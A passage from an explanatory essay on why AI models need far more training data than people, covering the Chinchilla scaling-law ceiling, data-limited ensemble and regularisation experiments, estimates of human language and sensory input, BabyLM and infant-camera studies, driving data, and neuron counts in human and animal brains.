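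These parallels are suggestive, but he chose them because they fit, and some of the evidence he cites counts against them. People who memorise more through spaced repetition (reviewing material at growing intervals) seem to understand it better too, so memorising does not always hinder abstraction. And people may retain few details of what they read simply because they saw each page only once.

Gwern also asks how large a model must become before more parameters stop helping it learn from each token, and why nobody knows. There are now two partial answers, one from a formula and one from experiments.

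### The ceiling in the scaling law

In June 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel considered whether larger models could make up for a lack of data. If each synapse counts as a parameter and leading models have about five trillion parameters (a guess), they would need 10 to 100 times as many to match the brain. But Patel argued that, according to the best-known scaling law, even unlimited parameters would cut the data a model needs by only about a factor of ten. He did not show the calculation, which takes only a few lines.

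Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published that law in 2022. People call it the Chinchilla law, after a model they trained on the strength of it:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E, about 1.69, is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

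1. The computation for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so a fixed budget can buy a larger model or more text. Raising N by 1% lowers the parameter term by α% of its value, and raising D by 1% lowers the data term by β% of its value. At the best split, these two gains are equal: α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.
2. The parameter term is therefore β/α = 0.28/0.34 = 0.82 times the data term. If we call the data term 1, the two add up to 1.82.
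3. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term disappears. The data term can then rise from 1 to 1.82 before the loss is back where it started.
4. The data term rises that much when the amount of text falls by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

In general, the largest possible saving is a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the constants from the original paper's figures and got about 0.35 for α and 0.37 for β, which lowers that maximum to about 7.

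A finite increase in parameters shrinks the parameter term but doesn't eliminate it. Going from 5 to 100 trillion parameters divides the term by 20^0.34, or 2.8, so it falls from 0.82 to 0.30. The data term can then rise to 1.53, so the model needs about 4.5 times less text.

| Increase in parameters | Less data needed (2022 constants) | Less data needed (2024 constants) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 1.7 times |
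| 10 times | 3.7 times | 3.5 times |
| 20 times (5 to 100 trillion) | 4.5 times | 4.1 times |
| 200 times (5 trillion to a quadrillion) | 6.5 times | 5.7 times |
| Unlimited | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |

Patel estimates that people's advantage over models is between thousands and millions of times, so on these figures size explains very little of it. He adds that different constants would not change the nature of the result, which is true over a wide range of values. With α at 0.34, no value of β gives a saving of more than about 19 times. With β at 0.28, a saving of 1,000 times would require α to be below 0.05, far below either estimate.

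The starting point affects the result more than the constants do. The calculation assumes a model trained at the optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often train small models on far more text than that, because small models are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) mentions ratios of 2,000 tokens per parameter, 100 times the optimum. A model trained at that ratio has too few parameters for its text, so making it larger would help a lot. For such a model, the same formula gives a maximum saving of about 140 times, which is still well short of thousands.

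Patel estimates that a person reads and hears about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Under the formula, an infinitely large model trained on that much text would have a loss of about 3.6, compared with about 1.9 for Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 3% and 14% for the correct next token.

This result depends on several assumptions. The law adds separate terms for parameters and text, so in the formula extra parameters never increase the loss, however little text there is, and never make the text more useful. The constants come from models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, so applying them at 100 trillion means extrapolating to more than 6,000 times the size of the largest model. The law also predicts average loss, which is a poor guide to particular skills.

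Most importantly, the constants apply to one way of training. A brain that learns by another method would have a different curve, and Patel concludes that this is true of people. The ceiling is therefore a strong argument against enlarging today's models with today's training, but it is no argument against a recipe like Gwern's, which is meant to change the curve.

### Large models on 200 million tokens

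Kim and colleagues, at Stanford, tested what happens when text is scarce but computation is plentiful. They expect this to become normal, because the computation developers use for pretraining grows about fourfold a year while web text grows by only 3%. They trained Transformers with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to match Patel's figure for a person. Under the 20-to-1 rule, a model trained on that much text should have only 10 million parameters.

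With ordinary training, the extra size hardly helped. The team tuned the learning rate and the number of passes through the text separately for each size, but ten times as many parameters still lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. Too many passes also raised the loss. The lowest loss with this recipe was 3.75. The Chinchilla law therefore overestimates the benefit of size here, because it has no term for the harm that extra size can do when text is limited.

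The remedy was much stronger weight decay. The usual setting is 0.1, which many developers simply take over from GPT-3. The best values turned out to be 0.8 for the smallest model, 1.6 for the next and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, the loss fell steadily with size:

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. The steady fall is what the theory behind double descent predicts for well-chosen regularisation, and it supports the part of Gwern's proposal that says an oversized network needs unusually heavy regularisation to generalise.

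But the same formula predicts little benefit from making networks very large. At 1.4 billion parameters, the second term is already down to about 0.04, so increasing the model to 100 trillion parameters would lower the loss by at most that amount. Kim and colleagues estimate that the ordinary recipe would need 2.09 times as much text to match the loss of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, and 2.29 times as much to match that of an infinitely large one. For 200 million tokens and this recipe, the answer to Gwern's question is that adding parameters beyond about a billion helps little.

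The team lowered the loss further by ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. The models differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the text. Three models with 300 million parameters each, 900 million in total, achieved a loss below 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size. With an unlimited number of models, the loss would approach 3.34.

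One explanation, from earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, is that text often contains several clues that each point to the right answer. A single network tends to learn one of them, after which further training does little to teach it the others. Separate networks happen to learn different clues, so together they cover more of them. This would also explain why the best members of an ensemble are not the best models individually. When Kim and colleagues gave each member more passes over the data and less weight decay, so that it overfitted somewhat, the limit for the ensemble fell from 3.34 to 3.27.

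Finally, they increased both the size and the number of members.

| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Less data needed than with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary training | 3.75 | – |
| One model with strong weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Tuned ensemble of 300-million-parameter models, unlimited number | 3.27 | – |
| Ensemble with unlimited size and number | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

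The last three rows are extrapolations from fitted curves, and the last one depends on two extrapolations. The best ensemble that the team actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, reduced the amount of training text needed by a factor of 3.75. Experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens gave similar savings, so the advantage may continue with more text, but nobody has tested this at the scale of a leading model.

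Besides lowering loss, the best ensemble scored on average 9% better than the best ordinary model on three sets of questions about science and everyday physical tasks. The team did not look at these questions until the end of the project. In a separate test, they took a finished Llama model with three billion parameters and trained it further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models scored 40.6% after four billion tokens, slightly more than the 39.2% that one model reached after 73 billion. Part of that gain came from better settings, because a single model also did much better with them than with the original ones.

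Having many connections also seems to matter more for learning than for storing what was learned. The team had an eight-member ensemble generate text, then trained a single new model with 300 million parameters on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage with an eighth of the parameters. Perhaps some of the brain's surplus synapses similarly help a person learn, even though what she learns would fit into far fewer. This is speculation, and an ensemble is not much like a brain.

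### The Slowrun

The best results so far come from an open competition in which the research group Q Labs lets people use unlimited computation to train models on 100 million tokens of web text. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported in March that an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total, had matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much data. Halfway through training, the models in the ensemble also began to run ten of their 30 layers several times for each token, which adds computation but no parameters.

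By June the figure had reached 12.9. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) explain how they built ensembles with less compute. They train a model in short cycles of two passes through the text. Each cycle starts with a high learning rate, which pushes the model away from its current solution, and ends with a low one, which lets it settle into another. They save a copy of the model at the end of each cycle, and these copies form the ensemble.

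Each new copy also learns from the previous one, which gives a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities show which wrong tokens were nearly right, so they are more informative than the text, which gives only the token that came next. This is true even though the previous copy learned from the same text. A final step sets each copy's weight using a small amount of text that none of them was trained on. It often gives more weight to copies that are worse individually but make different mistakes from the rest.

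The tenfold figure needs some care, because it depends on the reference model. Q Labs uses the published results of nanochat, a small open model, at each amount of text. These are easier to beat than the carefully adjusted baseline at Stanford, so a saving of ten here is not twice a saving of five there. Mandal and colleagues report enough losses to see where the improvement comes from:

| Training on 100 million tokens | Loss | Tokens the reference needs |
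|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 4.73 | 100 million |
| One 1.8-billion-parameter model, one pass | 3.80 | about 230 million |
| The same, four passes | 3.37 | 400 million |
| Eight separate models, 32 passes each | 3.05 | 1.0 billion |
| 128 saved copies, 256 passes in total | 3.00 | 1.2 billion |
| 480 saved copies to choose from, 960 passes in total | 2.99 | 1.29 billion |

A single model gives a saving of about four times before any ensembling. The gains shrink quickly at the bottom of the table, where almost four times as much training adds less than 10% to the saving. On questions from school science and similar tests, the largest version averaged 66.0%, compared with 64.4% for the eight separate models. That difference is small, since the uncertainty on each test is about one percentage point. On the easy science questions alone, the largest version scored 49%, compared with about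 25% for guessing, and people who have met twice as much language do much better.

### How close anyone has come to the brain's proportions

Gwern cites both the Stanford work and the Slowrun as consistent with his proposal, since both use oversized models, heavy regularisation and many passes. The method of Mandal and colleagues comes closest, because its learning rate swings up and down as he recommends. Their losses improved smoothly, without the sudden improvement he hopes for, and when they ran a single model through very many cycles, the later copies got worse. These results count against his proposal, but not decisively, because their model has less than a five-thousandth of the parameters he considers the minimum, and he would want to measure success on hard problems rather than by average loss.

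Comparing the number of connections for each token of text shows how much is still untested.

| Learner | Connections per token | Less data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 0.06 | – |
| Kim and colleagues, largest single model | 7 | 2.1 times |
| Kim and colleagues, best ensemble | 35 | 3.75 times |
| Q Labs, March 2026 | 180 | 10 times |
| Mandal and colleagues, 128 copies | 2,300 | 12 times |
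| Gwern's proposal, 100 trillion parameters | 750,000 | untested |
| A person (neocortex, language only) | 820,000 | – |

The data savings are measured against different baselines, and 128 copies of related models are not equivalent to one network of their combined size. Even so, on a logarithmic scale, the experiments have covered most of the distance from today's models to the brain's proportions, and they have found savings of 4 to 13 times. Savings in the thousands would require a new effect to appear within the remaining factor of 350.

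Testing whether more connections can make up for less experience would not be prohibitively expensive. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one pass of a 100-trillion-parameter model through 100 million words would take about 8 × 10²² operations. Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion parameters on each token, took about 3 × 10²⁴, enough for about 37 such passes. The harder parts would be holding some 200 terabytes of parameters in memory and finding training settings that work. Gwern expects the search for settings to cost far more than the final run. He suggests starting with small models and arithmetic, where it is easy to tell whether a network has learned the true procedure or memorised the answers.

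## How much experience people learn from

In the experiments so far, models with a surplus of connections needed 4 to 13 times less text. Whether that saving matters depends on how much data models need compared with people, and estimates of that differ by a factor of millions. Some people count only words and find that a model needs hundreds of thousands of times as much material as a person. Others count everything a child sees and conclude that the child has had more data than the model.

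### The basic sum

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, 18 years come to about 105,000 hours, or roughly 200 million words. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If each word counts as one token, 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times the person's total, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. Correcting for the difference between words and tokens would lower both ratios by a quarter.

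In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank estimates that a child who hears a lot of speech gets about a million words a month, which is close to Patel's rate. Where adults say little to children, the figure is nearer 100,000. Someone who reads two or three books a week adds about ten million words a year. The table compares Frank's totals with the roughly 11.6 trillion words in Kimi K2's training text.

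| Person | Words so far | Kimi K2's text is larger by |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 5, hears little speech | 6 million | 1.9 million times |
| Aged 5, hears a lot of speech | 60 million | 190,000 times |
| Aged 20, hears little speech, doesn't read | 30 million | 390,000 times |
| Aged 20, hears a lot of speech and reads | 400 million | 29,000 times |

Frank points out that even a child who has heard little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. So the smaller totals are enough for flexible reasoning, and Patel's 200 million is fairly generous.

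Some of a model's extra text gives it broader knowledge than a person has. No one reads all the tax codes, chemistry papers and computer programs in a training set, and a person who knows none of them has not learned the same things from less text. Frank also notes that psychologists test children on simple tasks with plenty of help, while researchers test models on hard reasoning problems. But fairer tests would not remove the gap, because adults who have heard or read at most a few hundred million words pass most of the tests that researchers give to models.

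### What the senses add

Children also see, hear and touch things. In a 2024 talk at Harvard, LeCun multiplied two million optic nerve fibres by ten bytes a second and by the 16,000 hours a child is awake in the first four years:

2,000,000 × 10 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

That is 1,150 terabytes, or 57 times as much as a training set of ten trillion tokens.

Knoche corrects three of the inputs. Measurements on guinea pig retinas suggest that each fibre carries about ten bits a second, not ten bytes. The two eyes see mostly the same scene, so he counts them as 1.2 eyes. Training sets have grown to as many as 40 trillion tokens. With these changes, the estimate for a 12-year-old is about 300 terabytes received through the eyes. That is four times the size of the training text as stored on a computer, or 15 times the information in it.

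Gwern calls the raw rate meaningless, because most of what people see is predictable. Someone at a desk sees nearly the same image for hours. Image models can represent a picture with a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and fairly small networks learn to predict those tokens. Patel allows 10 billion to 100 billion tokens for all the senses up to adulthood, or between 26 and 260 for each waking second. That would shrink the gap to a factor of between 100 and 10,000. But leading models also train on images, and Byrnes points out that a fair comparison has to count those.

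Byrnes's main objection is that people born blind, and people who can neither see nor hear, are about as capable as anyone else except at tasks that need the missing senses. As he remembers it, sight supplies more than 99% of the data that reach the brain, so blind people manage with less than a hundredth of the usual amount. Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words, but he gives no figures, and a deaf child whose parents sign can get a full language by sight.

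The abilities of blind people are strong evidence that people's intelligence doesn't come from the quantity of sensory data they receive, but they don't show that a learner could do without the senses. A blind child learns by touch and hearing that objects are solid, stay where they are and fall when dropped, which a sighted child also learns by seeing. This overlap would explain why blindness has so little effect on a child's intelligence, and why the count in terabytes is an overestimate of what a sighted child learns.

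Children may also get better data. Parents simplify their speech and respond to what a child says, and children can choose what to look at and ask about. In theory, a learner that chooses its own examples can need much less data. Gwern doubts that this choice explains much in practice, because children will watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game almost at random.

### What evolution supplies

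Another reply is that evolution did our pretraining for us. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it carries two bits, for a total of six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Patel mistakenly writes three gigabytes, which makes his argument look weaker than it is. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up about two terabytes, nearly 2,700 times as much as the genome could hold.

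A list of the brain's connections would not fit in the genome either. Identifying one of the 16 billion neurons in the cortex takes 34 bits, so listing the targets of 164 trillion synapses would take about 5.6 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is more than 900,000 times the capacity of the genome, only part of which relates to the brain.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar calculation in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) but drew a different conclusion. The genome can't list the brain's connections, but it can hold rules for growing them, and evolution has had to compress what an animal most needs into those rules. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hunt without being taught. Although the genome has no room for anything like a trained language model, it can hold a learning rule, a set of goals and a rough wiring plan, and these may greatly reduce how much experience a newborn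 needs.

Nobody knows which of these matters most. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist whom Patel interviewed, thinks evolution's more important discovery was what the brain tries to get better at. Curiosity is the best-studied example. In some Atari games, points are so rare that a program making random moves rarely scores, and a built-in reward for reaching new situations helps. Agent57, a DeepMind program with such rewards, was the first to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a common test set. But it needed billions of frames of play, so good goals alone don't make learning quick. Knoche reports that Byrnes doesn't think rewards explain much of the gap either.

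The brain's learning rule may also help explain why people learn from less experience than AI models, but this is uncertain. Researchers have proposed many rules that real neurons could follow, but according to Gwern, none has worked better than backpropagation in an artificial network.

### What players already know

Adults who pick up a new video game already have decades of experience. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much some of this knowledge helps by changing a game so that players could no longer use it. In the game, the player has to fetch a key and then reach a door, using platforms and ladders and avoiding spikes and an enemy. The researchers made several versions with the same layout and shortest route, and gave each one to 120 new players.

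| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of a danger | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
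| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Meaning, objects, surfaces and similarity all disguised | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the objects were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. In the hardest version, people moved almost at random, and many gave up even though the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The slowest players were probably the most likely to quit, so 20 minutes may be an underestimate.

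These results support the view that people learn quickly because they already know a lot, but they don't account for the whole difference between people and machines. In a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 inputs to finish, and 6,500 after new textures hid the familiar cues. A learning program needed about four million either way, some 600 times as many as people needed without the cues. In the full game, disguising everything slowed people down by a factor of 11, to 20 minutes. At the rate people played the smaller game, that is about 60,000 inputs, still far fewer than the four million the program needed there.

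Even in the hardest version, players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they had great trouble finishing the game themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. Prior knowledge can also hurt. In another small game, people walked straight to a princess, which ended the game, while a program making random moves found hidden rewards and scored nearly four times as much.

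Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, tried the reverse and gave a program human-like assumptions. Their program, EMPA, assumes that the world contains types of object, that objects of one type behave alike, that objects affect each other only by touching, and that a game ends when none of some type are left. With ten types of object, this still leaves more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets of rules. EMPA ranks them with Bayes' rule:

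P(rules | what happened) ∝ P(what happened | rules) × P(rules)

The last term is the same for every set of rules, so the ranking depends only on how well each set explains what EMPA has seen. EMPA deliberately touches objects whose effects it hasn't observed. It then uses the most probable rules to simulate possible moves and look for a way to win.

The team tested EMPA on 90 simple games, which both people and programs saw as coloured blocks. EMPA's learning efficiency, which combines how many levels a player wins with how few moves it takes, was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games. A standard deep learning program was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game about pushing boxes into holes, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 moves. The deep learning program took 250,000 moves to win two levels and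 had not won the rest after a million.

One commenter on Knoche's post argued that the two experiments support each other. People slow down when their assumptions stop working, and a program with the right assumptions learns about as fast as a person through ordinary inference, so the brain may not need a special learning algorithm. But the program, EMPA, received a list of objects and positions instead of an image, and the researchers wrote its assumptions in the same language that defines the games, so the right answer was always among its candidates. The assumptions were also not enough on their own, since EMPA failed many of the games when it explored randomly instead of planning its exploration. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether a machine could acquire such assumptions from experience, which pretraining would have to do.

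### Practice in imagination

EfficientZero V2, the system in Knoche's driving example, reduces the experience it needs in another way. One network turns the screen into a compact description, and another predicts how each action will change that description and the resulting reward. Before each move, the program samples several actions, uses its model to predict where each leads, drops the weaker half and searches further among the rest. It also reanalyzes past games with its improved model, so it can learn from the same game more than once.

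After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, EfficientZero V2's median score was 1.29, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human benchmark scores 1. Its results varied widely between games. It scored about 23,000 in Demon Attack, where the human benchmark is 2,000, but only 100 in Private Eye, where the benchmark is almost 70,000. It scored below the human benchmark on 11 of the 26 games, mostly ones that require long searches with few rewards. Knoche suggests that people do better on these games because they already have an idea of what is worth trying.

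Dreamer 4, a 2025 system, learned to simulate the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then practised only inside that simulation, and was able to collect diamonds in the real game, a task that takes thousands of steps. When only 100 of the recorded hours included the player's key presses, the system still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions.

Byrnes doesn't think that learning from simulated experience makes machines more like people. DeepMind's AlphaZero trained on about 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the rest, he would still count all 40 million, because no person plays that many games in imagination. He is right to count simulated games when comparing machines with people.

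### Tests that hold experience equal

Gwern finds it puzzling that pretraining takes so much data when networks often learn about as efficiently as people or animals in narrow, fair comparisons. Three sets of experiments trained networks on roughly the experience of a young person or animal.

The best-known effort to train language models on a human-scale amount of text is the BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) explains that the limit exists because a child can acquire language from less than 100 million words, while language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times more. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that the contest also has a scientific purpose, because experiments on a model are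 more likely to apply to people when its training more closely resembles a child's.

The standard training text in the 2025 BabyLM contest mixed speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles, conversations and simple encyclopedia articles (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). Models could go through it at most about ten times during training, because children don't hear the same sentences dozens of times.

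Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that models from the 2024 contest had learned a wide variety of grammatical constructions from this much text, including hard ones. But the organisers found that models trained on so little text could not reliably do new tasks given to them in the input. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits needed for this form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is more than ten times what Patel's average person has heard and read by 18, yet five-year-olds can already learn a new game from an explanation. The training texts contain no law or chemistry, so the need to learn many subjects cannot explain this part of the gap.

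The contest has so far given little support to the idea that children learn quickly because their data are better. The most popular approach in 2025 was a curriculum, which usually means easier material first, but changes to the network or the training objective worked better. Models that learned from pictures as well as text remained difficult to train. Some models that learned from a larger model's feedback did well, but scores in that category were generally lower than in the ordinary one. That category is a weak test of how parents help children learn, because a language model that corrects sentences is a poor substitute for a parent.

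*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the 2025 winner on standard language tasks in the 10-million-word category. The winning model learned by filling in missing words, and the choice of words to hide changed during training. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (July 2026) reported on entries from 18 teams. The leading entries used very different methods, including one that took account of the Chinese writing system. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a category for English, Dutch and Chinese in the main BabyLM contest, which has also merged pictures and interaction into its two standard categories.

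In a second experiment, *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera that an Australian boy wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings cover about 1% of his waking life. The network learned to match what adults said to what the camera showed at the time. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the recordings, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model trained on 400 million captioned pictures scored 67%. On pictures of objects against a plain background, the network's score fell to about 35%.

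This shows that a general learning method can pick up some nouns from a small part of one child's experience. A two-year-old also uses verbs, combines words and recognises a ball in a catalogue. The network also had help, because it was given the speech as written words and did not have to pick them out of a stream of sound.

The closest match in experience comes from animals. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, used earlier experiments on chicks that hatched in darkness and spent their first week with a single object turning through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, the chicks recognised the object from 11 new angles. The researchers rebuilt the chicks' chamber in a video game engine and recorded 80,000 images as a virtual chick moved through it. They then trained Transformers on these images to give similar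 descriptions to views less than a third of a second apart.

The networks recognised the object from new angles about as well as the chicks did. They did better with more images, and larger networks needed no more images than smaller ones. But the networks went through the images 100 times, and the researchers read out their answers with a simple classifier trained on labelled pictures, which the chicks never had. A version of the system that used no labels still did better than chance. Pandey and colleagues also estimate that a chick takes in 430,000 images on its first day, assuming ten a second and half the day asleep, so even a chick that sees only one object gets many images of it. There is little sign that networks need more data than a brain, at least for basic vision.

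### Learning to drive

Driving is the most common example, and the size of the gap depends heavily on what one counts. Patel puts a teenager's practice at 20 hours, or about 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. According to Knoche, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers have covered ten billion with its supervised self-driving software. Those totals are about 330,000 and 17 million times the teenager's.

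Knoche counts the teenager's 16 years of earlier life as part of the training, which adds about 93,000 waking hours. At the same average speed, Tesla's miles amount to 3,600 times as many hours, within Patel's estimate of a remaining gap of 1,000 to 10,000 times. Waymo's amount to only about 70 times as many.

Neither total measures how much data a car needs to learn. The cars drove many of those miles as part of a service, and most were probably uneventful. Companies also need miles to prove that their cars are safe. The United States has roughly one traffic death for every 80 million miles driven, so showing that a car does better than people takes hundreds of millions of miles, however quickly the car learned. New drivers also aren't expected to match experienced ones after 20 hours.

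Self-driving cars get plenty of imagined practice in simulation. Waymo trains its software on billions of simulated miles, using a simulator that generates what the cameras and laser sensors would record, and Tesla uses a simulator trained on its customers' video. Knoche therefore mostly blames the car's small computer, while Byrnes blames the lack of a good enough general learning algorithm. The teenager's advantage seems to be a broad understanding of the world that transfers to driving, whereas a car's software has had to learn much of that understanding through driving.

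### The data needed for each new skill

Patel's best argument is that if the trillions of tokens used in pretraining do correspond to evolution and childhood, a pretrained model should learn a new job about as quickly as an educated adult. A person who can program, for example, does not need 100 teachers to learn another programming language. But developers, he says, need at least hundreds of experts for each skill to write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. The advertised jobs include converting old documents into polished Word files and writing realistic legal reviews for company mergers.

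The models also practise each task far more. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a common form of reinforcement learning has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times and compares the scores. A pass-or-fail score gives at most one bit of information per attempt, whereas a student who gets the answer wrong can look at the solution and see which step was the mistake. A person can also learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but Patel says that millions of hours of demonstrations have not yet taught robots to do complex, open-ended work on their own.

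One good test compares how people and models learn a new skill from the same material. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar book for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online. The models translated noticeably worse than a person who had learned from the same book. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take the whole book as input, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person. So a pretrained model can sometimes learn from as little material as a person does, although this test covered only one person and one task, and the model needed the book in its input every time it translated.

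Patel's comparison is less controlled. Some of his experts help make a model reliable across thousands of variations, and a lawyer who reviews mergers has also had years of training. The gap for each skill is therefore probably much smaller than 50,000-fold, but there still seems to be one. Even Knoche, who thinks most of the overall gap disappears when examined closely, considers it possible that models will keep needing 100 times as much data as people.

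Neither he nor Patel expects this to prevent the automation of common tasks, because a company can train a model once and then run any number of copies. It is a bigger obstacle in work where the problems keep changing. Hundreds of experts can write examples of a routine merger review, but there may be only a few examples to learn from for a decision with no close precedent.

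## Whether human intelligence came from a larger brain or a different one

Both sides in the dispute about scale appeal to evolution, because it is the only process that has produced human judgement. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees six or seven million years ago, and brain volume in our line has roughly tripled since then. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* draws a parallel with AI. People with bigger brains have higher IQs on average, and models with more parameters do better on benchmarks, so intelligence seems to depend heavily on the number of neurons or parameters. Critics reply that human neurons and their wiring changed too. A third group thinks the biological change was modest and that culture accounts for most of the remaining gain in intelligence.

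### Counting neurons by dissolving brains

Biologists long used brain size as a stand-in for the number of neurons. In 2005, the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced the method behind the figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain. *All brains are made of this* describes the method. A detergent solution breaks open the cells of ground-up tissue but leaves their nuclei whole, so researchers can count the neurons' nuclei in a few small samples and estimate the total from them. The method gives a total for each region but destroys every connection, so it can't count synapses.

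The counts showed that brain size is a misleading guide, because the relation between size and number differs between groups of mammals, as *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians* explains. Within a group it roughly follows

brain mass ∝ (number of neurons)ᵏ

with k at about 1.55 for rodents and about 1 for primates. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as heavy, because its neurons are also larger. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only about ten times as heavy. Herculano-Houzel calculated that a rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain of about 35 kilograms.

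For a primate brain of 1.5 kilograms, her rule predicts about 93 billion neurons. The usual estimate for humans, 86 billion, is close to that, given how uncertain the count is. In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, her group adds that humans have the ratio of cortical to other neurons expected of a primate, and that this ratio is not the highest among primates. The human brain stands out for its total number of neurons. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts that total at about three times that of gorillas and orangutans, and calls the human brain a linearly scaled-up primate brain.

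This is good evidence that human brains follow the primate pattern in how they pack neurons. It is little evidence about what each neuron does, since a brain whose neurons worked in a new way could follow the same pattern.

An experiment on guppies comes closer to showing that the number of neurons matters. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, compared females from lines bred for large or small brains. Relative brain mass differed by more than 15%, and the number of neurons differed correspondingly. In earlier tests, large-brained females had been better at learning to tell two symbols from four. Breeding for brain size can thus improve learning within a few generations, which leaves little time for a new architecture to evolve. But the gains were on simple tasks, and guppies are very different from people.

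### Elephants, whales and ravens

Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found that the African elephant's brain has 257 billion neurons, three times the human number. But 251 billion of them are in the cerebellum, perhaps because of the elephant's unusual needs in sensing and movement. The elephant's cortex weighs about twice as much as ours and has about a third as many neurons.

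| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex, or its counterpart in birds |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Gorilla, orangutan | about 30 billion | about 8 billion |
| Pilot whale | – | 37 billion or about 3 billion, depending on the method |
| Macaw | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Raven | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

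Herculano-Houzel concludes that intelligence depends mainly on the number of neurons in the cortex. This is plausible, but it is narrower than the claim that intelligence depends on the number in the whole brain, which is inconsistent with the evidence from elephants. It also weakens the analogy with parameter counts. If the 251 billion neurons in an elephant's cerebellum contribute so little to its judgement because of where they are, we can infer little from a total until we know what the units do.

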